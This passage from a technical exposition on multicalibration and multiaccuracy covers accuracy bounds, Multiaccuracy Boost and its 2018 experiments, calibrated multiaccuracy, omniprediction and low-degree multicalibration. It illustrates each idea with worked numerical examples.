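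A wrapper that promises calibration at each prediction value does have to round, and rounding can add error. Let $p$ be a case's prediction before rounding and $q$ its prediction afterwards. The squared error for that case changes by

$$(q-p^*)^2-(p-p^*)^2=(q-p)(q+p-2p^*).$$

All three numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the second factor lies between −2 and 2. Rounding to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $\lambda$ moves a prediction by at most $\lambda/2$. The squared error therefore rises by at most $\lambda$. Globus-Harris and colleagues derive the same bound with $y$ in place of $p^*$. The increase comes near $\lambda$ only if the model is almost as wrong as possible on every case and rounding moves every prediction further from $p^*$.

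The 2017 algorithm rounds differently, by replacing each prediction with the average prediction in its interval, and its cost has an exact formula. Write each prediction as $p=\bar p+e$, where $\bar p$ is the interval's average and $e$ averages to zero. For one case, replacing $p$ with $\bar p$ changes the squared error by $-e^2-2e(\bar p-p^*)$. Averaged over the interval, the term $-2e\bar p$ vanishes and the change is

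$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,p^*)-\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The covariance measures how strongly predictions inside the interval vary with risk, and rounding removes that variation. Predictions confined to an interval of width $\lambda$ have a standard deviation of at most $\lambda/2$, and probabilities have a standard deviation of at most $1/2$, so the rise is at most $\lambda/2-\lambda^2/4$. In the worst case, the model ranks people perfectly but gives them nearly equal predictions, with half of the interval's members at its lower end, where the event never happens, and half at its upper end, where it always happens.

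Squared error rises much less for ordinary models. If the event happens to 52% of the people predicted at 0.52, to 57% of those predicted at 0.57, and so on, the covariance equals the variance and the rise is $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, which is $\lambda^2/12$ for predictions spread evenly over the interval. If the true rate increases less than half as fast as the prediction, rounding lowers squared error, because most of the differences in prediction that it removes were noise.

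| Interval width $\lambda$ | Limit, rounding to nearest grid point | Limit, rounding to interval average | Rise for well-calibrated, evenly spread predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0244 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.000008 |

In the earlier example from Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, people with predictions of 0.549 and 0.551 have true probabilities of 0.1 and 1. This is an extreme case of a tiny difference in predictions carrying a lot of information, yet rounding both to 0.55 raises squared error only from 0.2016 to 0.2025, because the two predictions were already so close.

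A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the squared error that rounding can add, but leaves fewer labelled cases in each cell. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, give both the lost accuracy and the need to tune $\lambda$ as reasons to avoid intervals during the correction. The algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues rounds after every step, but the rounding error does not build up, because the algorithm continues only while each step lowers the squared error by a fixed amount after rounding. Only the initial rounding of $h$ can therefore raise the output's squared error above that of $h$, by at most $\lambda$. Other methods round only once, at the end.

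### Adding the original model's level sets to the groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect accuracy without starting from $h$. They divide the population by the interval that $h$'s prediction falls in and add each resulting set to the group class. In the example, this adds two sets, the people for whom $h$ predicts 0 and those for whom it predicts 1. The starting predictor, the constant 1/2, is off by 1/2 on both sets. One patch lowers the prediction to 0 on the first set, another raises it to 1 on the second, and the new predictor equals $p^*$.

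The resulting guarantee depends only on the finished predictor, however it was made. Let $p$ be any predictor that is calibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ on every level set of $h$, for intervals of width $\lambda$. Lemma 5.2 of the 2017 paper states that

$$E[(h-p^*)^2]-E[(p-p^*)^2]\;\ge\;E[(p-h)^2]-(4\alpha+\lambda).$$

The left side is the gain in accuracy from replacing $h$ with $p$. The right side is the average squared distance between the old and new predictions, minus a small allowance.

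The proof takes four steps.

1. For a single case, write $h-p^*=(h-p)+(p-p^*)$ and square both sides. This gives $(h-p^*)^2-(p-p^*)^2=(h-p)^2+2(h-p)(p-p^*)$. After averaging, the first term on the right is the squared distance in the lemma. It remains to show that the average of $(h-p)(p-p^*)$ is at least $-(2\alpha+\lambda/2)$.
2. Replace $h$ with the midpoint $v$ of its interval. This moves $h$ by at most $\lambda/2$, and $p-p^*$ is never larger than 1 in size, so the average changes by at most $\lambda/2$.
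3. Take all the cases whose old prediction is in the interval around $v$ and whose new prediction is $u$. The factor $v-u$ is the same for all of them, so their average product is $v-u$ times the average of $u-p^*$. Calibration on the level set keeps that average within $\alpha$ of zero, and $v-u$ is at most 1 in size, so the product is at least $-\alpha$.
4. The definition of calibration exempts a fraction $\alpha$ of each level set. On the exempt cases the product is at least −1, so together they contribute at least $-\alpha$.

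Adding these up gives $-(2\alpha+\lambda/2)$, and multiplying by the factor of 2 from step 1 gives $-(4\alpha+\lambda)$. The published proof is slightly longer, and its last lines mistakenly have $4\alpha-\lambda$ instead of the lemma's $4\alpha+\lambda$.

If the correction changes the predictions enough, it must reduce the squared error. With $\alpha=\lambda=0.01$, the allowance is 0.05. If the root-mean-square change in the predictions is 0.3, the squared distance is 0.09, so the squared error must fall by at least 0.04. At these settings, the lemma guarantees an improvement only when the root-mean-square change exceeds about 0.22, which is a large revision for a trained model. For smaller changes, it only limits how much the squared error can increase.

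When calibration is exact and $h$ takes only the midpoint values, the allowance disappears and the inequality becomes an equation:

$$E[(h-p^*)^2]=E[(h-p)^2]+E[(p-p^*)^2].$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem for the triangle with corners $h$, $p$ and $p^*$, which has its right angle at $p$. The side from $h$ to $p^*$ is the longest, so moving from $h$ to $p$ always brings the predictions closer to the truth.

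*Omnipredictors* (2021) proves a similar bound without adding any level sets, for comparison models that are weighted sums of the functions in the class. Any such model that is far from the multicalibrated predictor must have a large squared error. For example, a hospital score might add a fixed number of points for each age band, clinic and diagnosis, where all of these are groups in $C$. Multicalibration on $C$ is then enough to keep the predictor's squared error within an allowance of the score's, although the allowance grows with the total size of the weights. A neural network is rarely a weighted sum of a short list of groups, so its level sets have to be added.

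### Within 6α of the best available model

A hospital often has several models to choose from, perhaps an old points score, a vendor's neural network and a decision tree built in-house. Let $H$ be the set of candidates, and add the level sets of every model in $H$ to the groups. A predictor that is calibrated on all of them satisfies Lemma 5.2 for each candidate, including the most accurate one, $h^*$. The squared distance in the lemma cannot be negative, so dropping it gives

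$$E[(p-p^*)^2]\le E[(h^*-p^*)^2]+4\alpha+\lambda.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also ignore any level set that holds less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the population, to keep the final model from growing too large. A model has at most $1/\lambda$ level sets, so the ignored ones hold at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. The squared error of a single case can rise by at most 1, so ignoring them adds at most another $\alpha$ to the model's squared error. With $\lambda=\alpha$, the total is $4\alpha+\alpha+\alpha=6\alpha$. The result is their Theorem 5.1, which they call best-in-class prediction, that some predictor is multicalibrated on $C$ and has squared error within $6\alpha$ of the best model in $H$.

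Nobody needs to know in advance which model is best. The comparison also holds separately on each level set that isn't too small. Among patients whom the vendor's network placed between 70% and 71%, the new predictions are nearly as accurate as the network's, and the same is true for patients whom the old score placed in that range. Patching $h$ directly doesn't guarantee this, because a patch can make predictions worse on part of a cell as long as it improves them more on the rest.

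With a tolerance of $\alpha=0.01$, the theorem allows squared error to rise by 0.06. Jin and colleagues report squared errors on test data, before any correction, of 0.2262 for a model that classifies skin lesions, 0.1831 for one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and 0.0589 for one that detects toxic comments. These errors are measured against outcomes, so they include the chance error that no model can remove. A rise of 0.06 would increase the skin-lesion error by about a quarter and roughly double the toxicity error.

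The allowance is too large to be useful for rare outcomes. If an event happens to a fraction $r$ of the population, a predictor that gives everyone $r$ has a squared error of at most $r(1-r)$ against $p^*$. This is below 0.06 for any event rarer than about 6.4%, so a constant guess already comes within the allowance of a perfect model. Capping the rise at 5% of the toxicity model's error would require $\alpha=0.0005$. With groups that may be as small as 10% of the population, the published limit on the number of patches is then about 2.6 quadrillion.

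But most of the $6\alpha$ comes from how the definition and the proof are set up. In each cell from step 3 of the proof, everyone has the same old midpoint $v$ and the same new prediction $u$. If the true rate in the cell is $r$, replacing $v$ with $u$ changes the cell's average squared error by $(u-r)^2-(v-r)^2$. This is at most $(u-r)^2$, which calibration keeps below $\alpha^2$, or 0.0001. The proof allows $2\alpha$ for the same cells, two hundred times as much. With the smaller figure, the total falls from $6\alpha$ to $2\alpha+\lambda+\alpha^2$, or about 0.03. This remainder covers the exempt cases, the ignored level sets and the coarse intervals. If every cell met the tolerance and $h$ were well calibrated inside its own intervals, the squared error would rise by at most about 0.0001.

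In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the correction reduced squared error by 0.079 for skin lesions, 0.040 for income and 0.007 for toxic comments. Their method adds small decision trees to the original model. The trees use only the model's output and the group memberships, and they are fitted to reduce squared error. The original income model was linear, so its accuracy had a good deal of room to improve.

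Once the new predictor exists, anyone with labelled cases that neither the training nor the patching used can run both models on them and compare the squared errors, instead of relying on the bound. If the root-mean-square change in the predictions is 0.1, the difference in mean squared error estimated from 10,000 such cases has a standard error of at most 0.002.

Starting from $h$ has a smaller worst-case increase in error than calibrating on the level sets. At $\lambda=0.01$, the error can rise by at most 0.005 with rounding to interval averages, compared with 0.06 under the theorem. But the smaller bound requires every patch to be a real improvement, and it compares the result with only one model. To compete with several candidates, a wrapper would first have to pick the best of them on labelled data. Calibrating on the level sets covers all the candidates at once and protects people at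 every level of the old predictions. A wrapper can use both methods by starting from $h$ and keeping its level sets on the list of groups.

### Costs the theorem does not cover

The lemma applies to a predictor that is calibrated on the population, but a wrapper is fitted to a sample. Suppose a cell has no bias, and the wrapper shifts its predictions to match the outcome rate among its $n$ holdout cases. If the true rate is $r$, the squared gap between the sample rate and the true rate averages $r(1-r)/n$. The cell's share of the population is about $n/N$, where $N$ is the number of holdout cases, so the patch raises overall squared error by about $r(1-r)/N$, whatever the size of the cell. With 10,000 holdout cases and a rate of 0.3, that is 0.00002, and a thousand such patches on separate cells would add 0.02. In practice the increase per patch would be larger, because a wrapper patches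 only the cells that look biased, and an unbiased cell looks biased when its sample rate is far from its true rate.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tables, images and text. In these runs, the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and avoiding overfitting could take a large search over those settings.

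The theorem also averages over everyone, so a group can lose accuracy while the population gains. In the earlier example, three equal groups of patients (older patients treated elsewhere, older patients at the clinic and younger patients at the clinic) have true probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. If the original model predicts 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, its average prediction for the clinic is 0.1 too low. Raising every clinic patient's prediction by 0.1 cuts the overall squared error from 0.0133 to 0.0067, but raises the squared error for older patients from 0 to 0.005. The bound of $6\alpha$ does not limit how much the squared error of a small enough group can rise. With $\alpha=0.01$, the squared error of a group that makes up 5% of the population could rise by 1, the largest rise possible, and the overall average would rise by only 0.05, which is within the 0.06 that the theorem allows.

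One remedy is to add to the list the intersection of each protected group with each level set of $h$. The proof of Lemma 5.2 then works inside each group, and the allowance applies to the group's own average error. For twenty groups and $\lambda=0.01$, this adds 2,000 sets. Many of them would be small, and a wrapper needs labelled cases in each set to check it.

These bounds apply only to squared error. A correction that lowers squared error can still make another measure worse, such as the share of correct yes-or-no decisions.

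The new predictor is also larger than the old one, because it includes every patch, and checking whether a patch on a level set of $h$ applies requires running $h$. A wrapper built on the level sets of three models may therefore have to run all three on every new case. In Theorem 5.1, the size of the final predictor is at most on the order of $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$, where $s$ is the size of the largest circuit needed to compute a group or a model in $H$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ is a billion. Like the limit on the number of patches, this is a worst case.

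The extra size matters most when the model has to keep a particular form. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the most accurate model in a fixed family may not be multicalibrated, and those that are may be less accurate. Patching the most accurate model makes it multicalibrated and more accurate, but the patched model may no longer belong to the family. A hospital that needs a score its nurses can add up by hand may have to choose between accuracy and calibration for every group.

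## What does the weaker guarantee, multiaccuracy, protect and cost?

Multicalibration is demanding mainly because a wrapper has to check every group at every prediction level. Multiaccuracy requires only that each group's average prediction match its average outcome. This takes far fewer patches, and for squared error the gain has an exact formula. But predictions within a group can still be badly wrong if their errors cancel out.

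### The correction is a projection

Let $1_S(x)$ be 1 for members of a group $S$ and 0 for everyone else. A predictor $p$ is exactly multiaccurate if

$$E[\,1_S(x)\,(y-p(x))\,]=0\quad\text{for every } S \text{ in } C.$$

If $C$ includes the whole population, the average error $E[y-p]$ is also zero. Both terms of the covariance between the error and membership of $S$, $E[1_S(y-p)]-P(S)\,E[y-p]$, are then zero. A multiaccurate model's errors are therefore uncorrelated with every group indicator, and no weighted sum of memberships helps to predict them.

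We can correct an original model $h$ by adding one number $w_S$ for each group $S$ a person belongs to, so that $p=h+\sum_S w_S 1_S$. If we choose these numbers to minimise squared error, the average error in every group is zero. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $w_S$ is $-2E[1_S(y-p)]$. This is zero at the minimum, which is the multiaccuracy condition for $S$.

To find the gain, write $h-y=(h-p)+(p-y)$, square and average:

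$$E[(h-y)^2]=E[(p-h)^2]+E[(p-y)^2]+2E[(p-h)(y-p)].$$

The correction $p-h$ is a weighted sum of group indicators, and each indicator has a zero average product with $y-p$. The last term is therefore zero, and the squared error falls by exactly the average squared size of the correction. The predictor $p$ is the projection of $p^*$ onto the set of predictors formed by adding weighted sums of group indicators to $h$, so it is the closest of them to $p^*$.

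Suppose a lender's model underestimates how often renters repay. The group class contains three groups, which are all applicants, renters, and applicants with a short credit history. Half of all applicants rent, and half of renters and half of non-renters have a short credit history.

| Applicants | Original prediction | True probability | Correction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, long history | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
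| Renter, long history | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| Owner, short history | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Renter, short history | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.25 | 0.65 |

On average, the original predictions are too low by 0.10 overall, by 0.225 for renters and by 0.125 for applicants with a short history. Half of each group is also in the other, so the three totals must satisfy $w_0+w_R/2+w_H/2=0.10$, $w_0+w_R+w_H/2=0.225$ and $w_0+w_R/2+w_H=0.125$, which gives $w_0=-0.05$, $w_R=0.25$ and $w_H=0.05$. The average squared correction is 0.02625, and the squared error against $p^*$ falls by the same amount, from 0.02875 to 0.0025.

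Every prediction is still off by 0.05, but the errors cancel within each group. The prediction for owners with a long history was exactly right before the correction and is now wrong. Adding renters with a short history to $C$ as a separate group would remove all the remaining error.

Most of this can still hold when a wrapper corrects group averages only to within a tolerance. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) show that adding a penalty of $\alpha\sum_S|w_S|$ to half the squared error gives a solution that is multiaccurate to within $\alpha$, meaning that the size of each group's average error, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is at most $\alpha$. The last term of the equation above then equals $2\alpha\sum_S|w_S|$, which is positive, so the squared error falls by more than the average squared correction.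 The fit may produce predictions below 0 or above 1, so they suggest alternating it with clipping until the predictions stay in range and the group averages are within the tolerance.

All of this depends on building $p$ by adding group totals to $h$. A multiaccurate predictor built differently can be far less accurate than $h$. For example, in the first section's group of 200 people, the predictor that gave each person the opposite of their outcome was multiaccurate. The multicalibration bound in the previous section, by contrast, holds however the predictor was built.

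### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues developed Multiaccuracy Boost to correct yes-or-no classifiers, which round a prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 1/2. It works as follows.

1. Split the cases into those that the original model put at or below 1/2 and those it put above.
2. Using fresh labelled data, train the auditor to predict the errors $p(x)-y$. Do this three times, on everyone, on the low side and on the high side.
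3. Take the audit whose output $a(x)$, a number between −1 and 1, correlates most with the errors. If the average of $a(x)(p(x)-y)$ is at most $\alpha$, stop.
4. Otherwise multiply the odds $p/(1-p)$ of every case covered by that audit by $e^{-\eta a(x)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and go back to step 2.

The auditor's output is negative where predictions are too low, so step 4 raises them. With $\eta=1$ and $a(x)=-1$, this multiplies the odds by 2.72. A prediction of 0.5 rises to 0.73, while one of 0.95 rises only to 0.98. Predictions stay between 0 and 1, so this method needs no clipping.

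The natural measure of progress for this update is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Multiplying the odds is the same as adding to their logarithm, and the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is $p-y$. The audit's result in step 3 is therefore the rate at which the update lowers cross-entropy. Kim and colleagues allow for audits that are accurate only to within $\alpha/4$ and set $\eta=\alpha/4$. Each update then lowers cross-entropy by at least $\alpha^2/16$. Since cross-entropy cannot go below zero, the number of rounds is at most $16/\alpha^2$ times the starting cross-entropy. If cross-entropy starts at 0.2 and $\alpha=0.01$, the limit is 32,000 rounds.

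Squared error has no such guarantee here, because its derivative has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, which is very small for confident predictions. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for half of a group, whose true probability is 0.6, and 0.99 for the other half, whose true probability is 0.7. The group's average prediction, 0.745, is higher than its average true probability, 0.65. Lowering everyone's log-odds by 0.25 moves the first half from 0.5 to 0.44, away from the truth, and barely moves the second half. Cross-entropy falls from 1.041 to 1.021, but the squared error against $p^*$ rises from 0.047 to 0.054. Someone who mainly cares about squared error should add to the predictions directly, as in the projection.

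Kim and colleagues also describe an auditor that fits the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the prediction. This derivative is very large for confident mistakes. If the auditor can learn it well, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Their experiments on faces used a variant of this auditor to make the corrections.

### What the do-no-harm theorem guarantees

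The split at 1/2 protects groups for which the original classifier already worked well. Let $\mathrm{er}_S$ be the share of group $S$ that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose $S$ makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, the auditor checks the group itself for errors in both directions, and $\alpha\le\beta\gamma$. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{er}_S(\text{new})\le 3\,\mathrm{er}_S(\text{old})+4\beta.$$

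Here $\beta$ is the average error that the audit can miss inside the group. It is at least $\alpha/\gamma$, because the audit averages over the whole population.

An example shows where the factor of 3 comes from. Suppose the original model predicts above 1/2 for 100 people in $S$, and 10 of them have outcome 0, so the model misclassifies those 10. After the correction, the group's average prediction must match its average outcome. If the 10 people with outcome 0 now have predictions near 1, their predictions are too high by a total of about 10. Predictions just under 1/2 for 20 of the people with outcome 1 could balance this, since each would be about 1/2 too low. The corrected model would then misclassify those 20 as well as the original 10, for a total of 30. The proof applies this argument on each side of the threshold, and the tolerance adds $2\beta$ per side, which gives the $4\beta$.

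The bound is loose. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a group that makes up 5% of the population, $\beta=0.2$ and the second term alone is 80%. Limiting that term to two percentage points would require $\alpha=0.00025$, which raises the maximum number of rounds in the example above from 32,000 to about 51 million. If the original classifier is wrong for 17% of a group, the first term alone allows the new one to be wrong for more than half of it, which is worse than random guessing. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect errors to increase in practice.

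They also show that multiaccuracy does make a group's classifications accurate if the class contains a function that nearly reproduces the group's correct answers. If that function is off by $\delta$ on average over the population, the group's classification error is at most $2(\alpha+\delta)/\gamma$. With $\alpha=\delta=0.01$ and a group that makes up 10% of the population ($\gamma=0.1$), the bound is 40%.

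### The 2018 experiments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on predicting income, a partly artificial disease, and gender from photographs of faces. Their gender classifier was a neural network trained on celebrity photographs, and it was 98.4% accurate on photographs of that kind. They then corrected it using two other collections. LFW+a has a demographic mix similar to the training data, with 21% women. PPB comes from the Gender Shades audit and balances gender and skin colour. They used 855 PPB images for auditing and 415 for testing. The auditor was a ridge regression on a compressed representation of each image, and it ran for 7 rounds on LFW+a and 5 on PPB.

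The main comparison was with retraining the last two layers of the network on the audit data, which requires access to the model's internals. For the other two tasks, the comparison was with separate networks trained on the audit data for each of four groups. The table gives the percentage of cases misclassified.

| Task | Group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
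| LFW+a faces | Everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB faces | Everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| | Darker-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| | Men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Income | Everyone | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| | Women | 9.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| | Men | 24.2 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Disease | Everyone | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
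| | Older women | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |

The overall error of 4.1% on LFW+a does not fit the paper's other results. Weighting the errors for women and men by their shares gives 4.9%, and so does weighting the errors for Black and non-Black people. If 4.9% is right, the overall error fell by half a percentage point. In every 1,000 images, the model made about 25 fewer mistakes on women and 20 more on men.

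The men's error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.7% to 3.2%. Three times the old rate is 2.1%, so the bound covers the new rate only because of the $4\beta$ term. The auditor did not have anyone's gender, so the theorem protects men only if the ridge regression could identify them from the image features.

Judging by the percentages, the number of misclassified darker-skinned women in the PPB test set fell from about 35 to about 11, out of some 88. The number of misclassified men rose from about one to four. Retraining did better on this dataset, but Kim and colleagues found that Multiaccuracy Boost could do better when they used fewer audit images. They think the method uses scarce data more efficiently.

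The choice of features given to the auditor affects the results. When Kim and colleagues replaced the compressed images with features from the network's second-to-last layer, the error for darker-skinned women on PPB after correction was 17.0%, compared with 12.5% using the compressed images. A network trained to tell men from women may discard information about skin colour that the auditor needs. The auditor's output also helps diagnose the model's errors. In the first round on PPB, the three highest-scoring images were of women, both Black and white. In the second round, the highest-scoring images were all of darker-skinned women.

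For the income task, the network was trained on data from 27,145 people to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the audit set contained 3,017 other people from the same source. The auditor was a decision tree of depth five, and neither it nor the network had access to race or gender. After 50 rounds, error had fallen for all four combinations of race and gender, though only from 4.8% to 4.5% for Black women. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that suboptimal training of the initial models may explain part of such gains.

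These figures are all classification errors, so they do not test the theory's claims about squared error. Moving a prediction from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its classification but hardly affects squared error, while moving one from 0.99 to 0.6 can change squared error a lot without changing the classification.

### Adding calibration on the whole population

Calibrated multiaccuracy, the intermediate combination from the first section, also requires calibration on the whole population. An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows how much this requirement can add. Each case has two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and $C$ contains the four groups defined by a single feature value.

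| First feature | Second feature | True probability | Least-squares fit | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

Many predictors are multiaccurate here. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/2, predicting $t$ in the first and last rows, $1/2-t$ in the second and $1-t$ in the third gets all four group averages right. The squared error against $p^*$ is $t^2$. The least-squares fit that starts from a constant has $t=0.375$ and an error of 0.14. It is far from calibrated, because the event never happens to the people for whom it predicts 0.375. Only $p^*$ itself, with $t=0$, is both multiaccurate and calibrated.

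Replacing each prediction in the fit with the outcome rate at that prediction gives $p^*$ in a single step. This raises the lowest prediction from 0.125 to 0.5 and lowers the middle one from 0.375 to 0. Many standard recalibration methods fit a rising curve, which cannot reorder predictions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in this example no rising function of a weighted sum of the groups achieves calibrated multiaccuracy with a tolerance below 0.1.

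Their algorithm patches the predictor until it is multiaccurate, then estimates its calibration error (the average gap between prediction and outcome rate, weighted by the number of cases at each prediction level) and recalibrates if that error is too large. Recalibrating can disturb the group averages, so the algorithm then patches again. Both steps reduce the squared error against $p^*$, and recalibration reduces it by at least the square of the calibration error, apart from a small loss to rounding. The number of passes is at most $1+8E/\alpha^2$, where $E$ is the starting squared error against $p^*$ and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. For a starting squared error of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 17.

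Adding calibration to multiaccuracy therefore takes little extra computation. Multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy both need on the order of $1/\tau^2$ calls to the weak learner, where $\tau$ is the correlation that the learner is guaranteed to find. The best upper bound cited in 2022 for full multicalibration was on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\tau^4)$ calls. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=0.05$, ignoring constants, that is 400 calls compared with 16 million.

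The combination also protects accuracy on measures other than squared error. Someone who uses a prediction to make a decision has a loss function, which measures how bad each decision is for each outcome. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that does nearly as well as the best rule in a given class for every loss function on a list. Gopalan and colleagues prove that calibrated multiaccuracy gives an omnipredictor for the losses behind linear regression, logistic regression and similar models. If the rules in the class give only yes-or-no answers, the result holds for every bounded loss.

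In a small test on artificial data with two clusters, the method had a log loss (cross-entropy) of 0.635, close to the 0.61 of a linear model fitted to that loss. An ordinary linear regression, fitted to squared error, had a log loss of 1.22. All three models had a squared error of 0.20 or 0.21.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that omniprediction does not require the group conditions. Suppose the outcome is 1 for half the population, in a pattern that no rule in the class can detect. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then as good as any rule in the class. Raising the prediction to 1 for the people whose outcome is 1, and leaving the rest at 1/2, moves every changed prediction closer to the truth, so the predictor still does as well as any rule in the class for convex losses. But its average prediction is now 3/4, while the true average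 is 1/2. A predictor can therefore be good for many decisions but wrong on average, even for the whole population.

The answer changes for a stronger condition, loss outcome indistinguishability. This condition compares real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn for each person by tossing a coin that lands heads with the predicted probability. It requires the predictor's advantage over each rule in the class to be about the same on both. A hospital could then estimate from the predictions alone how much using them would reduce its losses compared with each rule. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions on the losses, this condition is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

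How much extra data the calibration part requires depends on how one measures calibration. Casacuberta and colleagues discuss a 2026 result by Gibbs and Tibshirani, who proved that calibrated multiaccuracy needs more data than omniprediction when the measure is expected calibration error, which adds up the gaps at every prediction value. A weaker measure, proper calibration, counts only the miscalibration that affects losses such as squared error, and it avoids the need for extra data. Calibration also limits extensions beyond yes-or-no outcomes. In *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024), calibrated multiaccuracy for numerical outcomes is more efficient than multicalibration, but the calibration part makes its running time grow exponentially with the number of statistics that the predictor reports for each case.

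### Checking predictions inside each group

Calibration on the whole population does not prevent reversed predictions inside a group. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, restated here with patients. A third of the patients attend a clinic, and a certain symptom affects half of the clinic patients and half of the others. Outside the clinic, the event being predicted happens to exactly those with the symptom, while at the clinic it happens to exactly those without it. The group class contains clinic patients, other patients, those with the symptom and those without it.

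The least-squares fit predicts 2/3 for everyone with the symptom and 1/3 for everyone else. The average prediction is right in all four groups, and the event happens to two-thirds of the people predicted at 2/3 and one-third of those predicted at 1/3. The fit is therefore both multiaccurate and calibrated. Yet at the clinic, the event happens to every patient predicted at 1/3 and to none predicted at 2/3. Compared with predicting 1/2 for everyone, the fit lowers the overall squared error from 0.25 to 0.22 but raises it at the clinic from 0.25 to 0.44. The smaller the clinic, the closer its patients' predictions can get to the opposite of their outcomes.

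Low-degree multicalibration adds tests inside each group without looking at every prediction level. A predictor is degree-$k$ multicalibrated if

$$\big|\,E[\,1_S(x)\,p(x)^{j}\,(y-p(x))\,]\,\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S \text{ in } C \text{ and } j=0,\dots,k-1.$$

Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds a test of the average of the error times the prediction in each group. In the example, this average is −1/9 at the clinic, so the fit fails the degree-2 test.

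If the degree-2 conditions hold exactly, the average of $p^2$ in a group equals the average of $p\,p^*$. Expanding the square then gives

$$E_S[(p-p^*)^2]=\mathrm{Var}_S(p^*)-\mathrm{Var}_S(p).$$

The left side cannot be negative, so predictions cannot vary more within a group than the true probabilities do. If everyone in a group has the same true probability, they must all get the same prediction. This rules out the first section's example, where people with a true probability of 1/2 received predictions of 0 and 1. The equation also limits a degree-2 predictor's squared error in each group to at most $\mathrm{Var}_S(p^*)$, the squared error of the best single prediction for that group. Multiaccuracy does not guarantee this, as the clinic example shows.

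Degree-2 multicalibration also gives much of the overall accuracy guarantee. Gopalan and colleagues prove that an exactly degree-2 multicalibrated predictor $p$ satisfies Pythagoras's theorem against every function in the class, which can include the original model $h$. Their proof compares $p$ with $h$ using only two averages, $E[h(y-p)]$ and $E[p(y-p)]$. If both are within $\alpha$ of zero, the squared error of $p$ is at most that of $h$ plus $4\alpha$, minus the average squared change in the predictions. This is nearly the bound derived in the previous section by checking every level set of $h$, but it no longer protects people at each level separately. Calibrated multiaccuracy with $h$ in the class gives the same result, because multiaccuracy bounds the first average and calibration bounds the second.

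Degree 2 still misses some errors. Suppose a group has equal numbers of people predicted at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their true rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1 cancel in both the plain average and the average weighted by the prediction, so the group satisfies degree 2 exactly, although the prediction is 0.2 too high for a third of its members. Degree 3 detects the problem, but the average error it measures is only 0.006, so the tolerance has to be smaller than that.

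| Condition | What the auditor checks | What can still go wrong | Calls to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Average error in each group | Overconfident or reversed predictions in a group | order of $1/\tau^2$ |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | The same, and each prediction level for everyone together | Reversed predictions in a group | order of $1/\tau^2$ |
| Degree-2 multicalibration | Average error in each group, plain and weighted by the prediction | Errors that cancel across three or more levels | order of $1/\tau^2$ |
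| Full multicalibration | Each prediction level in each group | Errors in groups outside $C$ | order of $1/(\alpha^2\tau^4)$ |

Gopalan and colleagues also calculated that reaching a given degree-2 tolerance through full multicalibration takes far more data than aiming for degree 2 directly, more than 200 times as much at a tolerance of 0.25. They tested this on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. To create it, they fitted a neural network to real census records and treated its predictions as the true probabilities. They then drew new people from a model of the features and assigned their outcomes at random using those probabilities. They trained a second network on some of this data, corrected it for multiaccuracy, for degree 2 and for full multicalibration, and repeated the experiment on five random datasets.

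All three corrections reduced group errors on the data used to fit them. On new data, full multicalibration overfitted quickly, and its group errors rose unless the researchers stopped it early. Multiaccuracy kept the group averages right but did not correct the network's overconfidence. The degree-2 correction kept the group averages about as accurate as multiaccuracy did and also removed much of the excess variation in the predictions.

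## Can ordinary squared-loss training do the correcting?

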